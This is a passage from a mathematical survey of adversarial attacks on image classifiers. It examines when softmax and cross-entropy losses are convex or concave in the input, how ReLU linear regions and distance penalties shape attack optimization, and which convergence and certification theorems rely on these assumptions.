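The curvature does cause trouble when the attack also penalizes distance. In *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) minimize a score plus $\frac\lambda2\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$, where $x$ is the original input. They warn that using $-p_t$ as the score seems to create a useless local minimum very close to $x$. In the example above with $\lambda=5$, gradient descent with small steps stops at a distance of 0.066 from $x$, where $p_t$ is only 0.034. The best point is at a distance of 0.46, where $p_t$ is 0.64.

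Using $-\log p_t$ as the score removes the trap. This function is convex, though not strongly convex, for any softmax classifier with affine logits, and adding the penalty makes the objective strongly convex. In the example, the only minimum is now at a distance of 0.51, where $p_t$ is 0.75. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada ran Newton's method on four datasets, one with 131,072 features, and it converged in around ten iterations. Strong convexity gives an attacker this fast convergence, but here it comes from the penalty. With $K$ classes and $d$ features, at least $d-K+1$ of the Hessian's eigenvalues are exactly $\lambda$, so the classifier adds no curvature in those directions.

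### Three or more classes

Let $e_k$ be the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $p$ now be the vector of all $K$ probabilities. Softmax has the derivatives $\partial p_k/\partial z_k=p_k(1-p_k)$ and $\partial p_k/\partial z_j=-p_kp_j$ for $j\ne k$. In vector form, $\nabla_zp_k=p_k(e_k-p)$, and the Jacobian of the whole vector $p$ is $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. The product rule then gives

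$$\nabla_z^2p_k=p_k\Big[(e_k-p)(e_k-p)^\top-\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)\Big].$$

This is a difference of two matrices, neither of which has a negative eigenvalue, so the sign is open. Suppose the logits move in direction $v$, and let $\bar v=\sum_jp_jv_j$ be the average movement, weighted by the probabilities. The curvature of $p_k$ is

$$v^\top(\nabla_z^2p_k)v=p_k\Big[(v_k-\bar v)^2-\sum_jp_j(v_j-\bar v)^2\Big].$$

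The sum is a variance. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) identifies $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ as the covariance matrix of a categorical variable, which is a random draw of one class with probabilities $p$. So $p_k$ curves upwards when class $k$'s logit moves away from the average by more than one standard deviation, and downwards when it moves by less.

Suppose a softmax classifier assigns three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first class's probability has a curvature of $+0.096$ when only its own logit increases. The curvature is $-0.16$ when one of the other two logits increases and the other decreases by the same amount, so the probability is neither convex nor concave in the logits around this point.

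With at least three classes, $p_k$ always curves downward in some direction, such as one where $v_k$ equals the average $\bar v$ and the other components spread out around it. Upward curvature depends on the size of $p_k$, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits $(v_k-\bar v)^2$ to at most $(1-p_k)/p_k$ times the variance, and raising $z_k$ alone attains that limit. As a function of the logits, $p_k$ is therefore concave where it is at least one half and curves both ways where it is smaller, so it is not convex on any ball.

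An attacker changes pixels rather than logits. If the logits are affine in the input with Jacobian $J$, the input Hessian is $J^\top(\nabla_z^2p_k)J$. When pixel changes can produce every combination of logit differences, as they can for a typical $J$ with many more pixels than classes, both signs of curvature carry over to the input. The true-class probability is then not convex anywhere, even past the decision boundary. A Jacobian of lower rank could exclude the directions of negative curvature. This happens, for example, if all the wrong classes have identical logits, which reduces the problem to two classes.

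Convex logits would not guarantee that $p_k$ is convex either, because $p_k$ rises with its own logit and falls with all the others. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Parameter Convex Neural Networks* while designing networks that are convex in their weights, and they found no way to preserve convexity through softmax.

### Inside one linear region

If we fix which ReLU units are on (have positive input), every layer is an affine map, and so is the whole network up to the logits. Croce and colleagues write this map as $z=Vx+a$, where $V$ is the product of the layers' weight matrices after removing the units that are off. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a polytope called a linear region, which is the intersection of one half-space per hidden unit. Inside this region, the logits' Jacobian $J=V$ is constant, and the network is a softmax classifier with affine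 logits.

Strong convexity fails here. The matrix $J$ has $K$ rows, and adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so at most $K-1$ independent directions in pixel space affect the probabilities. That leaves at least 3,063 of 3,072 dimensions flat for ten-class CIFAR-10 images, and at least 149,529 of 150,528 for ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels. Every ball in input space contains part of the interior of some linear region. Along a short segment there in a flat direction, the probabilities and the cross-entropy are constant, whereas strong convexity would require a lower value at the midpoint than at the ends.

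The plain convexity of cross-entropy fares better. Its gradient with respect to the input is $J^\top(p-e_y)$, and since $J$ is constant within the region, only $p$ changes when one differentiates again:

$$\nabla_x^2(-\log p_y)=J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J.$$

The curvature along a pixel direction $v$ is the variance of the logit changes $Jv$ under the probabilities $p$, so it is never negative. The Hessian does not depend on the label $y$. Singla, Wallace and colleagues derived this exact formula in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019).

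Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) proved in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that the input Hessian of the cross-entropy is positive semidefinite almost everywhere, meaning at all inputs except a set of zero volume. Their theorem covers networks with only ReLU activations and with convolutional or fully connected layers, and it allows batch normalization. They also showed that the Hessian's rank is at most the number of classes, $K$. This bound tightens to $K-1$ because $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ sends the all-ones vector to zero. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) includes the same property in its theory of attacks that transfer between networks.

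A convex cross-entropy suits a targeted attack but not an untargeted one. Yao and colleagues call the untargeted problem "saddle-free" because the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, but an untargeted attack can still climb towards one edge of the region and miss a higher loss on the opposite side.

The low rank may also make attacks that use the Hessian less effective. Yao and colleagues tried attacks that multiply the gradient by the inverse of the input Hessian, as Newton's method does. On CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ attack using the plain gradient cut an undefended network's accuracy from 79% to 12%, while the inverse-Hessian version cut it only to 23%. They suggest that the low rank creates numerical problems for the solver, which is plausible because a matrix without full rank has no inverse. They also point out that heading for the decision boundary is more effective than just maximizing the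 loss, so the low rank may not fully explain the result.

When a prediction is confident, the loss has significant curvature in fewer than $K-1$ directions. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one of them 99% and spreads the rest evenly. Then $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ has one eigenvalue of about 0.0099, 998 of about 0.00001, and one of zero. Singla and colleagues prove that, as the number of classes grows and the total probability of the other classes goes to zero, the input Hessian approaches rank one and its curved direction aligns with the gradient. Near such an image, the loss of a large network resembles that of the logistic example, curved along the gradient and nearly flat in every other direction.

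### Where regions meet

Yao and colleagues warn that their theorem does not make the loss convex in the input. Their example is a staircase function that rises by one at 1 and again at 2. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, but it isn't convex. They attribute the problem to the discontinuity of ReLU, but ReLU is continuous at zero, and only its slope jumps there. Accordingly, Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define the boundaries between regions as the points where the network's input gradient is discontinuous.

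The usual test for convexity, as Zhou and colleagues state it, requires the Hessian to exist at every point. A condition that holds "almost everywhere" can exclude the boundaries between regions because they have zero volume, but any attack path from one region to another has to cross one. An upward jump in the slope along the path at that crossing is compatible with convexity, but a downward jump violates it, whatever the Hessian is on either side.

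A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show this. Let the logit difference in favour of the target class be

$$u(x)=-1-\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+2\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The network has three linear regions, divided at $x=0$ and $x=1$. The targeted loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$ is convex on each region but still has a bad local minimum. At $x=1$, its slope drops from $+0.88$ to $-0.88$, creating a ridge. The network predicts the target class for every $x$ above 3, but a targeted attack that starts at $x=0.5$ and takes small downhill steps moves left and stops around $x=0$, where the loss becomes flat and the target probability is 0.27.

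The jumps in the gradient also break its Lipschitz condition. Two points on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so no finite smoothness constant $\beta$ satisfies the condition. A ReLU classifier's probabilities are themselves still Lipschitz, because a finite network has finitely many regions and a bounded slope on each.

So a guarantee based on convexity holds only while the attack stays in its linear region. Croce and colleagues prove that if the decision boundary computed from the region's affine map is closer than the edge of the region, the distance to that boundary equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. For normally trained networks, though, they found the regions too small to yield meaningful guarantees. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020)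 reports that balls centred on training points tend to contain more regions than balls elsewhere, so the neighbourhoods that matter to an attacker may be among the most finely divided. Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation for a ReLU network is easy within a single region but NP-hard in general, because of the number of regions and how they fit together.

### Smooth activations

Activations such as sigmoid, tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, have no kinks, so the network has an input Hessian at every point. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* notes that a feed-forward network with bounded weights has a Lipschitz gradient if its activation has a bounded second derivative. This restores the smoothness that ReLU networks lack. But the logits are no longer affine, and their own curvature enters the loss:

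$$\nabla_x^2(-\log p_y)=J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J+\sum_{i=1}^K(p-e_y)_i\,\nabla_x^2z_i.$$

The added sum can have either sign. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) bounds the corresponding term for changes to a transformer's hidden states by $M\lVert p-q\rVert_2$, where $q$ is the correct distribution over outputs and $M$ limits the curvature of the logits. The same calculation works for changes to pixels, with $q$ replaced by $e_y$ or, for a targeted attack, $e_t$. When a classifier is confident in the true class, $p-e_t$ has a length of about 1.4, close to the largest possible, so the bound on the added term is near its weakest when a targeted attack starts.

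For an untargeted attack on a confident prediction the added term is small, but the other term is small too. With two classes and a logit difference $u$ in favour of the true class, the whole Hessian is

$$\nabla_x^2(-\log p_y)=(1-p_y)\big[p_y\,\nabla u\,\nabla u^\top-\nabla^2u\big].$$

High confidence shrinks both parts by the common factor $1-p_y$, so it can't make the positive part outweigh the other. In directions orthogonal to $\nabla u$, only the $-\nabla^2u$ term is left.

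Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, give a closed formula for that curvature. For a network with one hidden layer of weights $W$ and biases $b$, activation $\phi$, and output weights whose difference between the two classes is $a$,

$$\nabla^2u=W^\top\operatorname{diag}\big(a\odot\phi''(Wx+b)\big)W,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit adds curvature along its own weight vector, with the sign of $a_i\phi''$. For sigmoid and tanh, $\phi''$ takes both signs. For softplus, $\log(1+e^s)$, it is always positive, but ordinary training leaves $a_i$ free to be negative. Singla and Feizi's bounds over all inputs accordingly run from a lower limit that is negative or zero to an upper limit that is positive or zero. If the layer has fewer units than the image has pixels, some directions are again completely flat.

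Strong convexity is nevertheless possible in a network with hand-chosen weights. A layer of $d$ units that square their inputs can compute $u(x)=\lVert x\rVert_2^2-2$. The probability $\sigma(u(x))$ rises from 0.12 at the origin to one half at a distance of $\sqrt2$, and it is strongly convex on the ball of that radius, with $\mu\approx0.21$ in any number of dimensions. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, $\mu$ can be at most $2/r^2=1$ on this ball. The gradient is also Lipschitz there, so the full assumption holds on the ball.

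## Which theorems about attack convergence assume convexity or concavity?

Theorems that guarantee an attack will find the best perturbation in its budget usually assume that the score is convex if the attack lowers it, or concave if the attack raises it. For linear classifiers, a suitable score does have this shape. For neural networks, some theorems assume it, others rely on a distance penalty to create it, and others need only weaker assumptions because they guarantee only a local result.

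### Linear classifiers

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, consider an attacker who faces several classifiers and does not know which one the defender will use. In the simplest case, each is a linear two-class model that predicts a label of $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of $\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i$. The attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$ to minimize

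$$f(\delta)=\sum_iq_i\max\{y(\langle w_i,x+\delta\rangle+b_i),\,0\},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of facing classifier $i$. Each term, which they call a reverse hinge loss, is positive while classifier $i$ is right and zero once it is wrong.

The maximum of zero and an affine function is convex, so $f$ is convex on the whole space. If every $w_i$ has length 1, $f$ is also Lipschitz with constant 1. Perdomo and Singer conclude that PGD with raw gradients gets within $\tau$ of the lowest value of $f$ within the budget after $O(\varepsilon^2/\tau^2)$ steps.

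The proof tracks the distance from the current perturbation $\delta_t$ to the best one, $\delta^*$. Projecting onto the budget never increases this distance, so a step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$\lVert\delta_{t+1}-\delta^*\rVert_2^2\le\lVert\delta_t-\delta^*\rVert_2^2-2\alpha\langle\nabla f(\delta_t),\delta_t-\delta^*\rangle+\alpha^2\lVert\nabla f(\delta_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

When $f$ is convex, its graph never falls below its tangents, so the inner product $\langle \nabla f(\delta_t), \delta_t-\delta^*\rangle$ is at least $f(\delta_t)-f(\delta^*)$. A step from a suboptimal perturbation $\delta_t$ therefore brings the attack closer to the best perturbation, $\delta^*$, if the step size $\alpha$ is small enough. Without convexity, the downhill direction may lead away from $\delta^*$.

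Summing over $T$ steps cancels the intermediate distances. With $\alpha=\varepsilon/\sqrt T$ and a start at $\delta=0$, the average gap is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt T$. The proof then uses convexity again to show that the gap at the average perturbation is no larger than the average gap.

Linear classifiers satisfy this assumption, but the guarantee is modest. Perdomo and Singer used a budget of 2.3 and 40 steps to attack classifiers that separate handwritten 0s from 1s. If the weight vectors have length 1, each term of $f$ is the distance to a decision boundary, and the theorem allows a gap of $2.3/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.36.

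Bringing $f$ close to its minimum also doesn't guarantee fooling as many classifiers as possible. If some perturbation in the budget fools all of them, the minimum is zero and PGD approaches it, but every classifier can still be barely correct when $f$ is small and positive. If no perturbation fools them all, the one with the lowest $f$ need not fool the most classifiers. Perdomo and Singer chose budgets for which this second case can arise. The most accurate of their five classifiers still got 42% of the images right after the PGD-based attack, compared with 15% after an attack that used an exact search for the best perturbation. They also prove that this exact search is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow, even for linear classifiers.

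Perdomo and Singer state that they cannot prove guarantees for neural networks, where they also use a different loss, $\max\{2\sigma(z)-1,0\}$, with $z$ being the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Since $\sigma$ is concave above zero, this loss is concave wherever a linear classifier is correct, so the problem would not be convex even if the networks were linear. The attack still worked well against five ImageNet networks, reducing the accuracy of the most accurate one to 24.2%, compared with 55% for an attack on the average of their logits.

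### Assuming a concave loss for a network

Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, analyse attacks with momentum, which add part of the previous step to each new one. Let $S$ be the $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the image, $g_t$ the gradient of the cross-entropy $J$ at $x_t$, and $\nu$ the momentum parameter, between 0 and 1. The basic version of their attack is

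$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(x_t+\alpha g_t+\nu(x_t-x_{t-1})\big).$$

They assume that $J$ is concave and that its gradient is no longer than $G$ on $S$. With $\alpha=C/\sqrt T$, the average $\bar x_T$ of the points visited satisfies

$$J(x^*)-J(\bar x_T)\le\frac{\nu\,[J(x_T)-J(x_0)]}{(1-\nu)T}+\frac{(1-\nu)M}{2C\sqrt T}+\frac{CG^2}{2(1-\nu)\sqrt T},$$

where $x^*$ is the best point in the budget and $M$ is a bound on the squared distance to it. The gap therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

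The argument is the same as for linear classifiers, with the signs reversed. Concavity gives $\langle g_t,x^*-x_t\rangle\ge J(x^*)-J(x_t)$, so the gradient always has a component towards $x^*$. Momentum adds a term involving the previous point, and Tao and colleagues bound this term by applying the tangent inequality again between $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$. They use concavity once more to replace the average loss with the loss at the average point.

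One line of the proof equates $x_{t+1}+\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}(x_{t+1}-x_t)$ with a projection onto $S$, but this point can lie outside $S$. The repair is small because the distance inequality that the proof needs still holds.

A second theorem covers AdaMI-FGM, an adaptive version that divides each gradient coordinate by a running measure of its past size. The theorem's bound is proportional to $\frac1T\sum_i\lVert g_{1:T,i}\rVert_2$, where $g_{1:T,i}$ is the vector of the $i$-th coordinate's values at every step. This bound can be much smaller than the standard one if most coordinates are usually near zero.

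Neither theorem applies directly to the usual sign-based attacks. Tao and colleagues show that the iterated sign method is PGD with an unusual step-size rule, and they say it is unclear whether that rule converges even on convex problems. Their own algorithm also returns the last point, while the theorem is about the average of the points.

The rate guarantees little at the number of steps attacks normally use. Without momentum and with the best choice of $C$, the bound on the gap is $DG/\sqrt T$, where $D=\sqrt M$. But the gap for a concave loss is at most $DG$ before the attack takes any step, because the tangent at the starting point limits how far the loss can rise. The ten steps that Tao and colleagues used therefore reduce this bound to 32% of its initial value, and reaching 1% would take 10,000 steps.

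Tao and colleagues give no reason to think that a network's cross-entropy is concave, and their own results suggest that it usually isn't. The earlier midpoint argument also works for a $J$ that is concave on a ball centred at $x$. Since $J(x-\delta)\ge0$,

$$J(x+\delta)\le2J(x)-J(x-\delta)\le2J(x),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_y(x+\delta)\ge p_y(x)^2.$$

Under the theorem's assumption, if the network gives the true class a probability above 0.71, that probability stays above one half everywhere within the attack budget, so no attack can succeed. But AdaMI-FGM fooled Inception-v3 on 99.9% of 1,000 ImageNet images, nearly all of which the tested networks had classified correctly. The assumption fails on every fooled image that Inception-v3 had correctly classified with more than 71% confidence.

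For a ReLU network, the cross-entropy is convex inside each linear region, so the assumption that it is concave is false wherever the curvature isn't zero.

The curvature is a variance of logit changes in which every class has a positive weight, so it is zero only if all the logits change by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $J$ is concave on the budget, it must therefore be constant on each linear region there. Since $J$ is continuous and there are finitely many regions, it is constant on the whole budget. The ReLU networks that Tao and colleagues attacked can therefore satisfy the assumption only around images whose loss stays the same under every allowed perturbation.

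This result does not apply to networks with smooth activations, because their logits can curve. For two classes with a logit difference $u$ in favour of the true class, $J$ is concave where $\nabla^2u\succeq p_y\nabla u\nabla u^\top$. So $u$ must be convex there, and must curve enough along its gradient to cancel the curvature that softmax adds. The limit of $p_y(x)^2$ still applies.

### Strong concavity in theorems about training

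Adversarial training finds a perturbation of each training image that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The weight update depends on where that image is in input space, so theorems about this process must account for its location as well as its loss.

*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) shows why the location of the worst perturbed image matters. If that image moves at a bounded rate as the weights change, and the loss is smooth in the weights with a weight gradient that is Lipschitz in the input, then the worst-case loss is also smooth in the weights. The bounded-rate condition can fail even for a linear classifier. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the worst perturbation moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in a direction set by the sign of that pixel's weight, so the pixel's worst value jumps by $2\varepsilon$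 as the weight passes through zero.

Strong concavity in the input rules out such jumps because it allows only one best point. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, assume it on the $L_\infty$ ball around each training image. They measure how close an attack has come to finishing by the quantity

$$c(x_k)=\max_{x'\in S}\langle x'-x_k,\nabla J(x_k)\rangle=\varepsilon\lVert\nabla J(x_k)\rVert_1-\langle x_k-x_0,\nabla J(x_k)\rangle,$$

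where $x_0$ is the original image. This is the largest gain that the tangent at $x_k$ predicts for any point in the budget. It is zero when no allowed direction leads uphill to first order, and computing it takes only one gradient.

The meaning of a small $c(x_k)$ depends on the shape of the loss. With no assumption, the attack may have stopped at a poor local maximum or a saddle point. If the loss is concave, the true gap $J(x^*)-J(x_k)$ is at most $c(x_k)$. Strong concavity with constant $\mu$ also locates the best point. The tangent inequality at $x_k$ and the optimality of $x^*$ give

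$$J(x^*)\le J(x_k)+c(x_k)-\frac\mu2\lVert x^*-x_k\rVert_2^2,\qquad J(x_k)\le J(x^*)-\frac\mu2\lVert x^*-x_k\rVert_2^2,$$

and adding them gives $\lVert x^*-x_k\rVert_2^2\le c(x_k)/\mu$.

The training proof uses strong concavity to bound the error from replacing the exact worst-case input $x^*$ with the attack's output $x_k$. If the weight gradient changes at a rate of at most $L_{\theta x}$ as the input moves, this replacement changes it by at most $L_{\theta x}\sqrt{c(x_k)/\mu}$. Over $T$ training steps, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss then falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ to a floor proportional to $c/\mu$, where $c$ is the accuracy required of the attack. The theorem does not give the number of attack steps needed to reach that accuracy.

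Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's problem as "in general globally nonconcave", so they treat strong concavity as a local condition. They also note that ReLU and max-pooling violate the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem, the standard result for differentiating a maximum. ReLU also rules out strong concavity, because cross-entropy is convex on each region where the network is linear.

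With smooth activations, confident predictions make the condition hard to meet. For two classes, strong concavity with constant $\mu$ requires

$$\nabla^2u\succeq\frac{\mu}{1-p_y}I+p_y\nabla u\,\nabla u^\top.$$

At $p_y=0.99$, the logit difference must curve upwards by at least $100\mu$ in every direction, including directions unrelated to the class.

$c(x_k)$ is still useful without the assumption. Wang and colleagues attacked an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and grouped the results by $c(x_k)$. Groups with lower values had higher losses and lower accuracy, which supports using $c(x_k)$ to measure attack strength. This isn't evidence of concavity, because a low value is compatible with any local maximum.

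### Adding a distance penalty

Instead of assuming that the loss is concave, one can subtract something that makes it so. This is the approach of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They replace the fixed budget with a price for moving away from the original image $x$. In the Euclidean case, the attack maximizes

$$\Phi(x')=J(x')-\frac\gamma2\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2.$$

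Suppose that $J$ is $\beta$-smooth in the input. Its curvature then lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ in every direction, and the penalty subtracts $\gamma$ from it:

$$\nabla^2\Phi=\nabla^2J-\gamma I\preceq-(\gamma-\beta)I.$$

If $\gamma>\beta$, the penalized loss is strongly concave with constant $\gamma-\beta$ wherever the smoothness bound holds. This avoids the sign problem because the original loss can be convex, concave or a mixture of the two, as long as its upward curvature is bounded.

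Gradient ascent on $\Phi$ then has the fast convergence described earlier for strongly convex functions. Since $\Phi$ is also $(\gamma+\beta)$-smooth, each step of size $1/(\gamma+\beta)$ multiplies the squared distance to the best point by at most

$$1-\frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

For $\gamma=2\beta$ this factor is two thirds, so twelve steps leave less than 1% of the initial squared distance. That is much faster than the $1/\sqrt T$ rate for a merely concave loss.

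Strong concavity also helps with training. Sinha and colleagues prove that the input maximizing the penalized loss moves by at most $L_{x\theta}/(\gamma-\beta)$ per unit change in the weights, where $L_{x\theta}$ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the weights. The worst-case penalized loss is therefore smooth in the weights, and stochastic gradient descent reaches an approximately stationary point at the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate, apart from an error that depends on how accurately the attack maximizes the penalized loss. Both this error and the smoothness constant grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches $\beta$ from above.

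The cost is that a large penalty keeps the attack close to the original image. The best penalized point $x^*$ satisfies $\gamma(x^*-x)=\nabla J(x^*)$, and smoothness limits how far the gradient can grow on the way, so

$$\lVert x^*-x\rVert_2\le\frac{\lVert\nabla J(x)\rVert_2}{\gamma-\beta}.$$

This point also maximizes the loss within an ordinary $L_2$ ball of radius $\lVert x^*-x\rVert_2$, because no other point in that ball has a larger penalty. The penalized attack therefore solves a budget problem exactly, but the size of the budget depends on $\gamma$ and the gradient. Sinha and colleagues explicitly give up a prescribed level of robustness in exchange for guarantees at "small to moderate" levels. Their penalty also corresponds to a limit on how far the whole data distribution moves on average, so it can allow larger changes to some images than to others.

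The logistic example from the previous section shows how severe this drawback can be. Its weight vector had length 10, the true class had probability 0.982, and the decision boundary was 0.4 away from the image. The cross-entropy has $\beta=10^2/4=25$. The table compares the point that maximizes the penalized objective with the point where small-step gradient ascent from the image stops.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Concave everywhere? | Distance to best penalized point | Distance at which ascent stops |
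|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 25 | yes, just | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 12 | no | 0.82 | 0.018 |
| 4 | no | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When $\gamma$ is large enough to guarantee concavity, the attack finds the objective's global maximum but moves at most 2% of the way to the boundary. At $\gamma=12$, the global maximum is across the boundary, but the attack stops at a local maximum near the image. At $\gamma=4$, that local maximum is gone and the attack succeeds, even though the objective still isn't concave.

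This conclusion doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector. For any logistic classifier, with a penalty of $\gamma=\beta$, the best point can reach the boundary only if the logit difference at the image is at most 2, which corresponds to a true-class probability of at most 0.88. For more confident predictions, every penalty large enough to guarantee concavity everywhere also keeps the best point on the correct side of the boundary.

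For ReLU networks, the penalized loss can fail to be concave however large $\gamma$ is. Within one linear region, a large enough finite $\gamma$ outweighs the curvature of the cross-entropy, but the slope can jump upwards at the border with the next region. The quadratic penalty has a continuous slope, so it cannot cancel that jump. For example, $|s|-\frac\gamma2s^2$ has two separate maxima, at $1/\gamma$ and $-1/\gamma$, for every $\gamma>0$. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the best penalized input is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. They recommend smoother activations, such as sigmoids or exponential linear units, and suggest checking concavity approximately by computing the input Hessian at each training point.

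A distance penalty can do its job with less weight if the score is the logit difference. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, analyse a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that minimizes

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+a\max\big\{z_y(x')-\max_{i\ne y}z_i(x'),\,0\big\}.$$

In a ReLU network, the second term is affine on each of finitely many pieces of the input space, so the objective has Hessian $2I$ inside every piece, whatever the value of $a$. Sinha and colleagues have to outweigh curvature of the wrong sign, but here the second term has no curvature inside the pieces. The kinks between pieces can still make the whole objective non-convex.

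Rottmann and colleagues don't assume convexity. They prove that the attack converges to a stationary point if its step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough, and that a successful attack ends at such a point on the decision boundary. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the point need not be the nearest one on the boundary. The main geometric assumption is that stationary points are isolated. The distance term makes this plausible, because on each piece where the rest of the objective is linear, the objective is a quadratic with Hessian $2I$ and has at most one stationary point inside that piece.

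### Convergence near a single solution

A theorem can assume a much weaker shape condition if it covers only the end of the attack. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) presents MarginAttack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its objective is the distance from the original image $x_0$. The classifier appears in the constraint $c(x)\le0$, where $c$ is now the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, up to a small offset.

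The attack alternates between using the tangent of $c$ to step towards the decision boundary and reducing the distance to $x_0$ while keeping $c$ roughly constant. Under the $L_2$ norm, the second step slides along the boundary's tangent plane.

Their theorem assumes that a local solution $x^*$ is the only optimum in some neighbourhood. If the attack ever enters that neighbourhood and its step sizes meet certain limits, it converges to $x^*$. The proof gives a rate of at least $1/k^{\nu}$ for the value of the constraint after $k$ rounds, where $\nu$ is now an exponent between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the second move's steps shrink. It gives no rate for the distance to $x^*$.

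The shape condition concerns sideways movement. Let $P$ be the matrix that removes the part of a vector along the gradient of $c$ at $x^*$, again under the $L_2$ norm. At the solution, the line from $x_0$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so $P(x^*-x_0)=0$. If the second move is $-h_km(x)$, with step size $h_k$, the condition is

$$\langle Pm(x),P(x-x_0)\rangle\ge\omega\lVert P(x-x_0)\rVert_2^2$$

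for some constant $\omega$ between 0 and 1. It ensures that the second move reduces the sideways error. In the proof, this multiplies the squared error by $1-2h_k\omega$, apart from a term of order $h_k^2$ that fades as the steps shrink.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the boundary itself need not be convex. Their condition holds if $c$ is convex in the neighbourhood, and it also allows $c$ to be "not too concave".

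For the $L_2$ norm, we can calculate how concave the boundary can be before the condition fails. Suppose that the boundary bends towards $x_0$ around $x^*$ like a sphere of radius $R$, and that $x^*$ is at distance $r$ from $x_0$. Close to $x^*$, the second move shrinks the sideways error at a rate proportional to $1-r/R$, so the condition requires $r<R$. If $r$ were larger than $R$, points on the boundary to either side would be closer to $x_0$, and $x^*$ would not be a local solution. The condition therefore requires little more than that $x^*$ be a strict local minimum of the distance.

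This makes the assumption far more realistic than concavity on the whole budget. The theorem also allows the gradient to jump, as it does in ReLU networks, if the gradient exists at $x^*$ and its direction changes in proportion to the distance from $x^*$. A solution inside a linear region meets these conditions, but one on a kink between regions generally doesn't. However, $x^*$ may be far from the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the theorem doesn't show that the attack will reach the right neighbourhood.

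Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, try to reach the best point in the whole budget without assuming concavity. They follow a continuous uphill path, confine it to the budget and nudge it away from saddle points. They prove that the path ends at the best perturbation of size $\delta$ if the loss is twice continuously differentiable around almost every point and has finitely many critical points, at least $\delta$ apart, each with an invertible Hessian. For the cross-entropy of a ReLU network, a critical point inside a linear region would violate the Hessian condition, because the loss is flat in some directions there.

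Even for smooth losses, the conclusion is too strong. Haldar and Song argue from first- and second-order optimality conditions, which can identify a local maximum but don't show whether another is higher. The one-dimensional loss $F(s)=(s+0.1)^2-0.3(s+0.1)^3$, with a budget of 1 around $s=0$, meets all their assumptions. Its critical points are at $-0.1$ and about 2.12, and its slope at the start is positive. The path climbs to $s=1$, where the loss is 0.81, but the loss is higher at $s=-1$, where it is 1.03.

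## Which theorems use curvature to bound the size of a successful perturbation?

Some theorems bound the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, regardless of how an attack proceeds. A certificate proves that every successful perturbation has at least a certain length, so it holds against any attack, including those that don't use gradients. An attack guarantee proves that some perturbation of at most a certain length succeeds. Bounds on slope or curvature are enough to prove both. Some theorems also assume convexity, which mainly strengthens the certificate and so helps the defender.

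Let $f(x)=z_y(x)-z_j(x)$ be the logit difference between the true class $y$ and one other class $j$, with $f(x)>0$ and $g=\nabla f(x)$. Let $r(x)$ be the length of the shortest perturbation that brings $f$ to zero. With more than two classes, a certificate must hold for every $j$, while an attack has to succeed for only one. Linearizing $f$ at $x$ gives the estimate $m(x)=f(x)/\lVert g\rVert_2$ for $r(x)$, and most of the results below adjust this estimate up or down.

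### Dividing the margin by a slope

The basic certificate comes from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Let $L_R$ be the largest value of $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_q$ within distance $R$ of $x$ in the $L_p$ norm, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For a perturbation $\delta$ no longer than $R$, adding up the slope along the segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

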